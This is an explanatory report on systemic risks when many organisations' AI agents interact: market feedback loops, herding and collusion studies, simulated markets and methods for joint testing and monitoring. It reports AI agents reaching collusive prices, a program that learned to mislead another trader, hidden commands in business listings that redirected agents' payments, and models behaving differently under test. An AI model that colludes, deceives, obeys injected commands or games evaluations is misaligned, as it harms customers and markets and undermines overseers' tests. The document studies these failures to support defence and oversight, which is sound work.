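The third column assumes that the number of actions each action triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of chance events. Under this assumption, about 41% of shocks trigger nothing at n = 0.9, while a few trigger a hundred actions or more. A supervisor who had watched several shocks fade could easily conclude, wrongly, that the market was safe.

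The model also shows why a deployer cannot work out its spillover by examining only its own agent. In the pension example, suppose one fund's agent accounts for €5 million of the €50 million in sales that follow each 1% fall, so it contributes 0.05 to the total of 0.5. If the fund removed the rule, the market's total fall would shrink from 2% to about 1.8%. But if the other funds reacted more strongly, so that the total with this fund was 0.9, removing the rule would reduce the fall from 10% to 6.7%. The same agent adds about eighteen times as much harm in the second case.

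Agents that retry failed requests can overload a shared service. If a request fails with probability f and the agent keeps resending it, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − f). Suppose a booking service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 600. If a fault makes half of them fail, retries raise the load to 1,200 a minute. This is above the service's capacity, so some requests will keep failing for a while even after engineers fix the fault.

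### Estimating n

The simplest estimate uses only counts. Over long periods, the variance of the number of actions divided by its mean is 1/(1 − n)², which gives:

n = 1 − √(mean/variance)

If a market averages 100 large sales a day with a variance of 400, n is 1 − √(100/400) = 0.5. If the variance is 10,000, n is 0.9.

This estimate is too high if news itself arrives in bursts, because ten agents that sell after the same announcement look much like one agent that sells and nine that follow. Statisticians can use the exact timing of events to separate the two cases, but the results depend heavily on their assumptions. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, studied price changes in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. They found that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998, when an average shock would have grown by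 less than half, to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, and they suspected that automated trading was the cause. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets*, studied the same contract but allowed the influence of each price change to fade much more slowly. They found an n close to 1 throughout, which would mean that even in 1998 the market was near the point at which shocks stop fading.

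Kohli proposes estimating κ by multiplying two slopes. One measures how far the price moves when agents trade, and the other how much agents trade after the price moves. In the pension example, the slopes are 1% per €100 million and €50 million per 1%, so κ is 0.5. An authority could compute both slopes from public prices and the agents' combined trades, without seeing any client's account.

Kohli tested an index built on this idea in 240 simulated markets, using the first half of each simulation to forecast the worst agent-driven falls in the second half. In markets it had not been fitted to, the index explained 56% of the differences in these falls. It also explained 56% without κ, so its predictive power came from the size of the agents' trades, the market's volatility and the price effect of a sale. An authority with a limited budget should probably measure those three first.

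Deployers have better evidence than either method uses. An agent's log may show whether the agent had just read a price or a news item when it sold, which the counts leave out. The log doesn't prove why the agent sold, because a language model's stated reasons for an action aren't always the real ones.

### Why n rises under stress

In a crisis, the sales that follow a price fall lower the price by more than usual because fewer people are willing to buy. If the same €100 million of sales lowers the price by 1.8% instead of 1%, and the agents react as before, n rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the total effect of a shock rises from 2 times the initial shock to 10 times.

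Agents and their clients may also react more strongly after large market moves. Risk limits that do nothing on a calm day take effect after a large loss. In Kohli's model, the chance that a client talks to their AI adviser on a given day rises from 10% after a day without any market movement to 55% after a move three times the normal size. These figures are assumptions, though research on human investors supports the direction of this effect.

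The feedback loop, however, weakens as it grows. Studies of large orders find that price effects grow roughly with the square root of an order's size, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, and each additional sale moves it less than the last. Kohli found no explosive falls at any level of adoption up to 15% of the market. When the square-root effect was removed and risk rules were applied to every agent, the worst falls more than tripled as the agents' share rose from 5% to 20%, but the estimated κ was still only 0.06. Large shared sales can therefore do serious harm even with very little feedback.

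### The Flash Crash of May 2010

The best-documented case of automated traders disrupting a market lasted less than an hour. American regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 that afternoon, in an already nervous market, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

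High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, and because the selling program was tied to volume, the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken over five hours.

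The feedback loop involved trading volume as well as price, so testing the selling program in a simulated market where nobody reacted to it would have revealed no problem. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, but trading in individual shares remained disorderly for several minutes, and some shares sold for a cent.

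These programs followed fixed rules, so none of them was an AI agent in the sense used here. The regulators' account is also disputed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing false orders on the day of the crash. Automated trading can thus turn a large sale into a crash, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

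### Prices that rise without an agreement

Agents can also harm outsiders by keeping a price steady. If two sellers each learn that cutting prices only leads the other to do the same, both may settle on a high price without discussing it, and customers then pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion.

The leading evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices more often or responding faster to its rivals.

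In the 2020 working paper, margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) rose by about 9% on average at stations with a local competitor and did not rise at stations without one. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The 2024 published version reports the same pattern. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add just over 2 cents to the price.

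The study is persuasive because the rise appeared when two competing stations adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software had just predicted demand better, a single adopter should have gained too. The rise also took about a year to appear, which fits programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other. The study's weak point is that it inferred which stations used the software, so a station that changed its manager or pricing policy could look like an adopter. An assessor who examined only one station's software would have missed the effect, because it depended on what the competing station used.

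In a simulated market, competing language-model agents arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their prompts greatly affected how high the prices went (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*). *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a 2026 survey of trading agents, describes a related experiment in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to mislead another trader who relied on the posts, and increased its own profit by about 50%. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

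### Whether AI traders herd

Herding means ignoring your own information to follow the crowd. The best-known experiment found that language models herd less than people do, although regulators often list herding among the dangers of AI in finance. In that experiment, reported in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the US Federal Reserve System repeated a 2009 study of finance professionals, using four language models in place of the professionals.

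In the experiment, an asset is normally worth 50. There is a 15% chance of an event that makes it worth either 0 or 100. If the event occurs, nearly all traders receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In each of eight rounds, every trader sees the earlier trades and states what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. One of them then trades, and the price adjusts.

| Decision | Finance professionals | AI | AI told to decide optimally |
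|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Follow one signal, do not trade on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| No trade whatever the signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could reduce price bubbles, but the AI traders avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful evidence. In one session, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once when Claude 3.7 received a bad signal. A good signal is 7/3 times as likely if the asset is worth 100 as if it is worth 0, so three more buys than sells make the odds about (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, in favour of 100. The bad signal divides those odds by 7/3, leaving 5.4 to 1 and an expected value of about 84. The price was 62, so Claude 3.7 should have bought. It used only its own signal, valued the asset at 30 and sold.

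When Hansen and Lee told the models to make optimal decisions, the models took account of earlier trades and followed the crowd in 47% of their decisions. A firm that deploys a trading agent will almost certainly tell it to make as much money as it can, so the last column may be closer to real use than the third. The models were also sensitive to labels. With green as the good signal and red as the bad one, they followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours swapped, this fell to 51%, and they traded the wrong way round in a quarter of decisions.

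In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI model, given that almost everything it reads is public. This is the most serious objection to applying the paper's result to markets. The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, so traders who followed their signals often made different decisions. But if 200 agents read the same announcement and each relies on its own analysis, all 200 may sell at once. None of them would have herded by Hansen and Lee's definition. Low herding therefore doesn't rule out correlated trades, which move the price.

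Other experiments give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put models in a trading game that reliably produces bubbles among people, and most kept prices near the asset's true value. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in which optimistic beliefs spread and inflated prices, and a study in which models copied the analysts' ratings they were shown. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders show many patterns seen in human investors, but act on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. Whether agents herd seems to depend on what they can see and what goals they are given, which makes it hard to generalise.

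### How to build and check a simulated market

Laboratory games have a handful of traders. To estimate effects on a whole market, researchers build agent-based simulations, in which many simulated traders act separately and their combined orders set the price. Kohli's is a good example because most of the steps are explicit:

1. Decide what prices would do without the agents. Kohli reused runs of daily returns, about 20 days long on average, from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, so that calm and turbulent days stay together.
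2. Give the agents rules. Each client's agent forms a view of every share, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents follow a volatility limit like the pension funds', and 30% halve their holdings after a loss of 15%.
3. Decide how trades move prices. Kohli used the square-root effect and let 5% of the outstanding pressure from past trades fade each day.
4. Run the market twice with the same random events, changing only the feature under study.
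5. Compare the simulated prices with real ones, and repeat the runs under different assumptions.

Kohli found that when agents managed 1% of the market, they caused a five-day fall of more than 0.6% in only 1% of periods. That threshold rose to 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. The agents checked risk every day and traded immediately. They caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates.

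The number of companies supplying the models made almost no difference to these falls. Kohli's explanation is that common risk rules move money out of the market altogether, while differences of opinion mostly move it from one share to another. Using different models therefore does not protect against a risk rule that they all follow, but it did help when one provider's model went wrong. False bad news that reached only the agents of a provider with 80% of the market lowered prices by about 1.1%, compared with 0.2% for a provider with 10%.

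Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The 2020 crash, in which these shares fell by about 40%, became nearly 9 percentage points deeper. The 2008 crisis became slightly shallower at its lowest point because the agents had sold early and begun to buy back, which they don't have time to do in a sudden crash.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because a simulation can match ordinary market statistics equally well with or without the feature it was built to study. Annual volatility was 18.9% in the real data, 19.5% in the simulation without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the simulation gets the rare falls right. Kohli's agents are also equations rather than language models. The results show what would happen if AI advisers followed such rules, but we don't yet know whether they do.

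*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) compares language models in a simulated market with people in laboratory markets. This is the right comparison for researchers who want the models to stand in for people. To predict the effects of deployed agents, they would need to compare the simulated models with records of deployed agents, which are scarce. The standard statistical measure of herding compares the proportion of investors buying a share with the proportion expected if they decided independently. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied this measure to agents trading in live markets.

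There may not yet be much trading by agents to measure. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expected to keep their jobs for some time. But agents can also influence prices by advising people, because people who follow the same advice can sell together, just as agents can. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions.

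### Project Logos and results that age

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The partners are building a simulated market in which language-model agents will act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. The project's poster also lists stress conditions and possible remedies as topics, and a working prototype and a report as planned outputs. Neither output seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and in late November Business Quarter described the work as continuing.

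Comparing managers that use language models with managers that follow fixed rules in the same market should show whether language models add to the risk that fixed rules already create. The comparison alone will not show how a particular bank's agent behaves, because the result is specific to the combination of model, instructions and market tested.

A deployer can't assume that a finding still holds after the model or its instructions change, and either can change within months. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro, which developers have since replaced with much more capable models. A better model might notice the earlier trades without a prompt, and then herd more. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of the company's staff, and researchers re-ran each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. The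 choice of model affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, however, one instruction reversed the main result. Deployers should therefore record the model version and instructions with every test, and repeat the test when either changes.

Tests can mislead even when they are repeated. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, mentions evidence in the speech *Agents of change* that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A simulated market might then look calm because its agents have recognised that it is a simulation.

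### A power grid with many buyers

Agents that trade electricity share a physical grid as well as a market. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and every cable and transformer can carry only so much power, whatever the price.

Suppose 100,000 households let agents charge their electric cars, and a supplier announces that power will be cheapest from two in the morning. If every agent starts a 7-kilowatt charger at two, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. On one street, 60 cars draw 420 kilowatts through a transformer built for 400, so the street may lose power even if the country has plenty. If the agents then see a high price at two and all move to three the next night, the same jump in demand happens an hour later.

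Darius and colleagues explore such risks in a smart-grid scenario in which AI agents at several levels manage and trade electricity. They identify four patterns: trading agents that herd and make prices unstable, tacit collusion in the energy market, chaotic prices when different kinds of agents interact, and emergent communication through signals that nobody designed. The third pattern matters to anyone who plans to prevent correlated action by using different models, because agents that differ can also destabilise a market. The scenario illustrates what could happen, but Darius and colleagues do not estimate how likely it is.

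Some remedies are easier here than in finance. If each car's agent picks a random start time between two and three, demand rises by about 12 megawatts a minute, which operators can follow. The households lose nothing as long as the cars are fully charged by morning. A shareholder who waits an hour to sell may get a much worse price, so traders have a reason to act first that car owners lack.

### Delays

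In the self-exciting model, slowing agents down does not reduce the total number of actions, which depends only on n and not on how quickly one action triggers the next. If every order had to wait a minute, the same crash would take longer. A delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a buyer noticing a bargain or a member of staff stopping a faulty agent.

Prices also recover a little as the effect of earlier sales fades. Kohli gives a formula for an order spread evenly over H days when a share ψ (psi) of its price effect disappears each day:

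Peak effect compared with selling at once = [1 − (1 − ψ)^H]/(ψH)

With ψ at 5%, spreading a sale over five days reduces the peak effect by about 10%, and spreading it over ten days reduces it by 20%. The formula assumes that price effects grow in proportion to the size of the sale.

Making everybody act at different times works better than giving everybody the same delay, because if all fifty pension funds must wait an hour, their sales still arrive together. Kohli had more success by combining different risk limits for different agents, slower execution, and a brake on the agents' share of trading. Together these changes cut the worst falls in the simulation by 63% without any measurable cost to clients. Using more model providers changed the falls by 0.2%.

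A fund could adopt a slower selling schedule on its own, but if the others don't, it sells after them at a lower price. Market rules are therefore a better way to stagger selling than relying on one deployer to do it voluntarily. The rules would need exceptions, because a fund that has to pay pensions tomorrow cannot take ten days to raise the money.

### Market-wide halts

In June 2026 Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a question for the central banks' simulation work, not a plan, and Breeden did not discuss delaying transactions. Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and raised the same idea in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).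 *Dissecting AI Trading* similarly suggests that regulators could require certain wording in agents' prompts. Hansen and Lee found that wording can change trading a great deal, but such a rule would be hard to enforce on firms that profit from different wording.

A circuit breaker pauses a market after a large price move. The strongest evidence for circuit breakers is the five-second pause in 2010. In the self-exciting model, pauses are most valuable in the most dangerous loops. If a pause comes after five rounds of selling, 97% of the expected damage has already happened at n = 0.5, but only 41% at n = 0.9.

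How well a trading pause works depends partly on who is there when trading resumes. In 2010, the pause gave traders a moment to see that prices made no sense, and they bought. If most participants were agents with the same risk rule and data, they might keep selling. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues for separate market segments that keep people able to trade as a fallback. This would make a pause more useful, though someone would have to pay those people to stand by in quiet years.

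American exchanges stop all share trading when prices fall 7% in a day. The agent-driven falls in Kohli's simulation were mostly 1% to 2% over five days, so the halt would rarely have applied. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would interrupt trading on many days when prices were falling for good reasons. Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 theoretical paper that traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it. Agents could do this faster than people.

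Trading halts also need a central venue to impose them. At the ECB's 2026 forum on central banking, the economist Tobias Adrian warned that AI may bring fast automated trading to private and fragmented markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well. A firm that can't sell shares during a halt may sell bonds directly to a dealer, spreading the fall in prices to the bond market.

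Some harm is done before any control can take effect. Trades can often be reversed, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 after the Flash Crash, but a halt cannot undo an irrevocable payment. A halt would not help with the petrol stations, because their prices did not change suddenly.

A kill switch stops particular agents, such as those running on one faulty model, without closing the whole market. To use it, the authority has to know which orders come from that model, and exchanges do not usually record this. Switching the agents off can also have the same effects as an outage. If the agents had been buying as well as selling, a falling market would lose buyers. Any firm that relied on its agent to raise cash for the day's payments would need a manual fallback.

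## How organisations can test their agents together

Contagion, shared mistakes and market loops all depend on how separate organisations' agents respond to one another. The most direct way to estimate these effects would be to run the agents together before anyone relies on them. But organisations usually cannot inspect or run copies of their counterparties' agents, so none of them can test the combined system. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap.

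There are three substitutes for a full test, and each reveals something different.

| Method | Set-up | What it can reveal | Main cost | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated counterparties | One deployer builds stand-ins for other firms' agents | How its own agent copes with behaviour the deployer thought of | Staff time and computing | The stand-ins may not resemble the real agents |
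| Shared sandbox | Several firms connect their agents to a practice environment where no action has real effects | Failures caused by differences and conflicting goals among the firms' agents | An operator, common software and every participant's time | Firms may enter agents that differ from those they deploy |
| Monitoring across participants | Firms send records of live activity to a common operator | Patterns in real use that no firm can see alone | Permanent data links and analysts | Agents may act alike for an innocent reason |

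### Simulated counterparties

The easiest stand-in to build is a copy of the deployer's own agent, which Reid and colleagues mention as an option. But copies behave like the original. If the buyer in the coffee order had tested its agent against a copy of that agent, both would have read the delivery date as 7 March, so the test would have passed.

A better test uses deliberately varied stand-ins. The buyer could give them different models, date formats, units and goals, and include some that answer late or lie. Copies of real supplier messages, with the prices removed, would help make the stand-ins realistic.

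The deployer then measures how often a deal goes wrong and who bears the loss. Rare failures take many runs to find. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed published trial of this kind, which was run by Microsoft. In a simulated market, 100 customers' agents ordered from 300 businesses' agents. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. All the customers and businesses were invented. The businesses were restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another.

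Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wanted, so if a meal costs $12 on average, its value is $24. A customer who pays $10 for the right meal at a restaurant with the outdoor seating they asked for gains $14. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $10. The researchers added up these gains and losses over all purchases to get consumer welfare, then compared it with the best possible result.

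When the market gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that best result. When the agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The most important finding for outsiders was that customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although in the mildest case it was about 4.5 times. A restaurant with good food and a slow agent could therefore lose most of its trade. The firm that deployed the customers' agents might not notice, because its customers would still get their meals.

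The researchers also had some businesses put false claims or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these, but hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. An honest restaurant's losses therefore depend partly on what model its customers use, which the restaurant cannot control.

These results show what can happen when agents trade, but they are weak forecasts of any real market. One team designed every agent, and developers have since released much better models. The market was also static, so no business could respond to lost orders by answering faster.

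Simulations can also show groups of agents using up a shared resource. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and others in which language models drew on a fishery, a pasture and other resources that renew themselves if used sparingly. Given neutral instructions, the models exhausted the resource in most rounds, although they could have sustained it.

### Shared sandboxes

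In a shared sandbox, each organisation brings its own agent. A food sandbox might connect the agents of ten wholesalers, thirty suppliers and two banks, with invented orders and money. The sandbox's operator would simulate an ordinary week, then repeat it with the payment vendor offline for three days and count the suppliers that run short of cash.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents that can do little and expanding as confidence grows. They also suggest injecting faults, such as contradictory answers and malformed messages, to see whether the system contains or amplifies them. In a joint attack test, the operator compromises one agent to see how far the damage spreads.

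Comparing the results of joint tests with those of separate tests shows how much the interaction between agents matters. Suppose a buyer's agent mishandles 2% of orders when tested alone and a supplier's agent mishandles 3%. If these errors are independent, at least one agent errs on 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%, of orders. If 12% go wrong when the agents work together, the other 7 or so percentage points need another explanation, such as the agents disagreeing about dates. Both sets of tests must use orders of similar difficulty, or the gap may only mean that the joint test was harder.

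A sandbox is especially useful for finding problems that arise from conflicting interests, because a real supplier's agent may use tactics the buyer's staff never considered. A stand-in supplier bargains only as hard as they told it to. But the number of combinations of agents grows quickly, so the operator can test only a small sample. If ten firms each have three versions of their agent, there are 59,049 combinations.

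Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is building the largest sandbox of this kind that has a published plan. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, AI agents will run organisations in a small economy and will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses.

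ARIA first planned to launch this Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to go live in early 2027, so there are no results yet. Under ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), anyone in the world will be able to compete for a multi-million-pound prize pool. Open entry and paid attackers should be good at exposing weaknesses. The results will be less useful for estimating how often ordinary agents fail, because teams competing for a prize may build very different agents from those a wholesaler uses.

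ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has nearly £50 million, which also pays for research and tools. Its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. Food wholesalers could manage with a much simpler sandbox, but few small suppliers could pay for even a modest one.

### Exercises across the financial sector

Banks and exchanges already rehearse crises together. SIFMA (2026), an American securities industry association, reported on a November 2025 exercise with nearly 1,000 participants. The scenario combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a market infrastructure failure and a cyberattack.

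Newer exercises include AI, mostly as a threat. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), 88% of British financial firms surveyed expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. In October 2026, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. The authorities planned a December exercise on coordinating their responses to several AI-related incidents at once, and the Bank of England will include such a scenario in its 2027 stress test of firms' operations. The G7 finance ministers approved similar discussion-based exercises in October, according to Sellers's *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026).

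None of the published descriptions includes running firms' own agents together. The exercises can still test whether staff could take over from an agent, because a cloud failure would stop many agents too. Organisers would learn more if each firm also gave the scenario to a test copy of its agent and recorded what the copy tried to do. For example, they could find that 30 banks' agents all tried to move deposits to the same place within a minute, which a discussion among managers might miss. The central banks' simulated market should help test whether trading agents also act alike.

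### Monitoring live activity

Monitoring avoids the problem of unrealistic agents because it observes the ones in use. Participants send selected records to a common operator, such as a marketplace or an industry body, which looks for patterns across firms. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for prices that move together, bids that reinforce one another and similar changes in supply or demand. For the wholesalers, a simple measure would be the share of expected payments sent by ten o'clock each morning. If that share fell from 95% to 50% across firms that don't deal with one another, the operator could suspect a common vendor long before the dairy's payday.

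Agents may act alike without sharing a fault. For example, payments drop on public holidays, and sellers may all raise prices because fuel costs more. An operator can compare firms that use a suspect vendor with similar firms that don't, but not if nearly everyone uses the same vendor. Monitoring also detects harm only after it has begun. To shorten the delay, Reid and colleagues propose automatic limits on activity, with thresholds kept secret from participants so that their agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

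A trial in 2025 showed that pooling evidence can help competitors to detect problems. Swift (2025), whose network carries payment messages between banks, worked with 13 financial institutions to detect fraud using federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place. According to Google Cloud, a technology partner, each bank trained a copy of Swift's model on its own data and returned only the changes to the model. A server then combined these changes to improve the shared model.

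In Swift's trial, which used ten million artificial transactions, the shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. It is hard to judge how useful the model would be, because a doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% of frauds or from 45% to 90%, and the announcement included no false-alarm rate.

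The trial also did not involve agents dealing with one another, and models can probably learn to detect fraud more easily than agent failures. Banks have years of confirmed frauds to train on, but there are few labelled examples of agents from different firms causing harm together. An operator would therefore have to start with simple measures like the morning payment share.

### Adding up exposures without revealing them

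In the payment outage, the wholesaler most needed to know how many other firms relied on the same vendor, and for how much. Each competitor knows its own figure but may not want to disclose it. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a way for firms to learn the total without revealing their individual figures to one another or to a central body.

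Suppose three wholesalers each send less than €10 million a day through the vendor's agents, in whole millions. The total must therefore be below €30 million. They do all their sums on a circle of 30 numbers, like a clock that runs from 0 to 29:

1. Each wholesaler privately sends each of the others a random number from 0 to 29.
2. Each takes its own secret figure, adds the random numbers it received and subtracts those it sent. If the result is outside the range 0 to 29, it adds or subtracts 30 until it fits. It then publishes the result.
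3. Everyone adds up the published numbers, again subtracting 30 until the answer fits.

Say A sends 14 to B and 25 to C, B sends 19 to A and 8 to C, and C sends 3 to A and 22 to B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret figure (€ million) | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Random numbers received | 19 + 3 = 22 | 14 + 22 = 36 | 25 + 8 = 33 |
| Random numbers sent | 14 + 25 = 39 | 19 + 8 = 27 | 3 + 22 = 25 |
| Secret + received − sent | −15 | 16 | 12 |
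| Published number | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The published numbers add up to 43, and subtracting 30 gives the true total of €13 million. The method works because each random number is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The others learn nothing about A's secret 2 from its published 15, because the random numbers make every possible result equally likely, whatever the secret is.

The same method can count the firms that use a vendor if each enters 1 for yes and 0 for no. The wholesalers can also learn how concentrated the exposure is by running the method a second time on the squares of their figures. The squares add up to 4 + 49 + 16 = 69, and dividing by the square of the total gives 69/169, or 0.41. Three equally exposed firms would score 0.33, and a single firm with all the exposure would score 1. Abbe and colleagues find the calculations fast enough for several thousand participants.

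The total can reveal a single firm's figure. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can subtract them from 13 to get A's. In a group of 200 firms, the other 199 would all have to cooperate. A firm's figure may also leak when it joins. If the total rises from 13 to 19 and the other firms' figures stay the same, the newcomer's exposure must be 6. Groups should therefore be large, and they shouldn't publish a new total each time one member joins or leaves.

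The basic method also assumes that nobody cheats. More elaborate protocols can withstand groups of dishonest participants, and *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes using them to calculate expected shortfall without revealing firms' portfolios. But they cannot detect whether a firm entered a true figure. Abbe and colleagues argue that privacy removes the main reason to lie, and would rely on inspections and penalties to address the remaining reasons. Their argument is weaker if a high total could lead to stricter rules, because every firm would then benefit from a lower total.

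Firms that report honestly may still measure different things. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* notes that even supervisors receive data on bank exposures with different definitions and reporting dates. If one wholesaler enters its average daily payments and another enters those from its busiest day, the total will be precise but hard to interpret. If two wholesalers use different vendors that rent the same underlying model, each will enter its own vendor, and the total will miss the shared model.

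### Tracing an event across organisations

After something goes wrong, an investigator needs to follow the chain of actions from one firm to the next, but the firms' logs may use different names and order numbers for the same deal. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system, a trusted common log and signed records.

The identity system links each agent to an organisation, and any counterparty can check the link. Some payment networks already have part of such a system. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop and both banks in a card payment recognise that an agent made the purchase.

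A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. In the coffee order, the buyer's agent would sign a record of the order number, quantity and date, and the supplier's agent would sign a record of what it received. If the two records matched, an investigator would know that nobody had altered the message and could examine how each agent had interpreted it. If they differed, the investigator would check the systems that carried the message.

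Each firm can keep the full record of its orders private and deposit only a short fingerprint computed from it in the common log. If somebody later changed the record, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in the log.

A signature commits a firm to its version of events but doesn't prove that version is true. A cheesemaker's agent could sign its false report of 5,000 cheeses as easily as a true one. The signature would still help the wholesaler trace the figure back to the cheesemaker. For longer chains, Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each piece of data with its origin and passing the label on at every step. The label has to travel separately from the text, because an agent that summarises a message may leave the label out.

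The main practical problem is that vendors may adopt different standards, so a wholesaler's identity system might not recognise a supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues find no obvious body responsible for connecting the systems.

### Getting competitors to take part

Competition law makes firms cautious about joint tests, because rivals who exchange planned prices may break the law even if they meet to discuss safety. An independent operator can reduce this risk by using invented products and prices, and by publishing only which failures occurred. The firms should agree these limits with their lawyers, and ideally with the competition authority, before the test. Pricing agents also need their memories wiped afterwards, since they could otherwise learn during the test that rivals match every price cut and use that knowledge in the real market.

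Commercial secrets are easier to protect. Abbe and colleagues say that financial firms rely heavily on trade secrets because many of their methods have been hard to patent. A firm can keep its agent on its own computers and connect it to the sandbox over the internet, so that others see only the agent's messages and actions. Microsoft's simulated market already works this way. Rivals could still infer a firm's bargaining strategy by observing enough deals, so the operator should hide which firm owns each agent and limit the number of rounds.

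Free riding is harder to prevent. Suppose a joint test of the vendor's agent costs €400,000 and would save each of the 200 wholesalers €5,000. If all of them share the cost equally, each pays €2,000 and saves a net €3,000. But a wholesaler that stays out saves the full €5,000 if the vendor corrects the agent for everyone. If fewer than 80 take part, each participant pays more than it saves.

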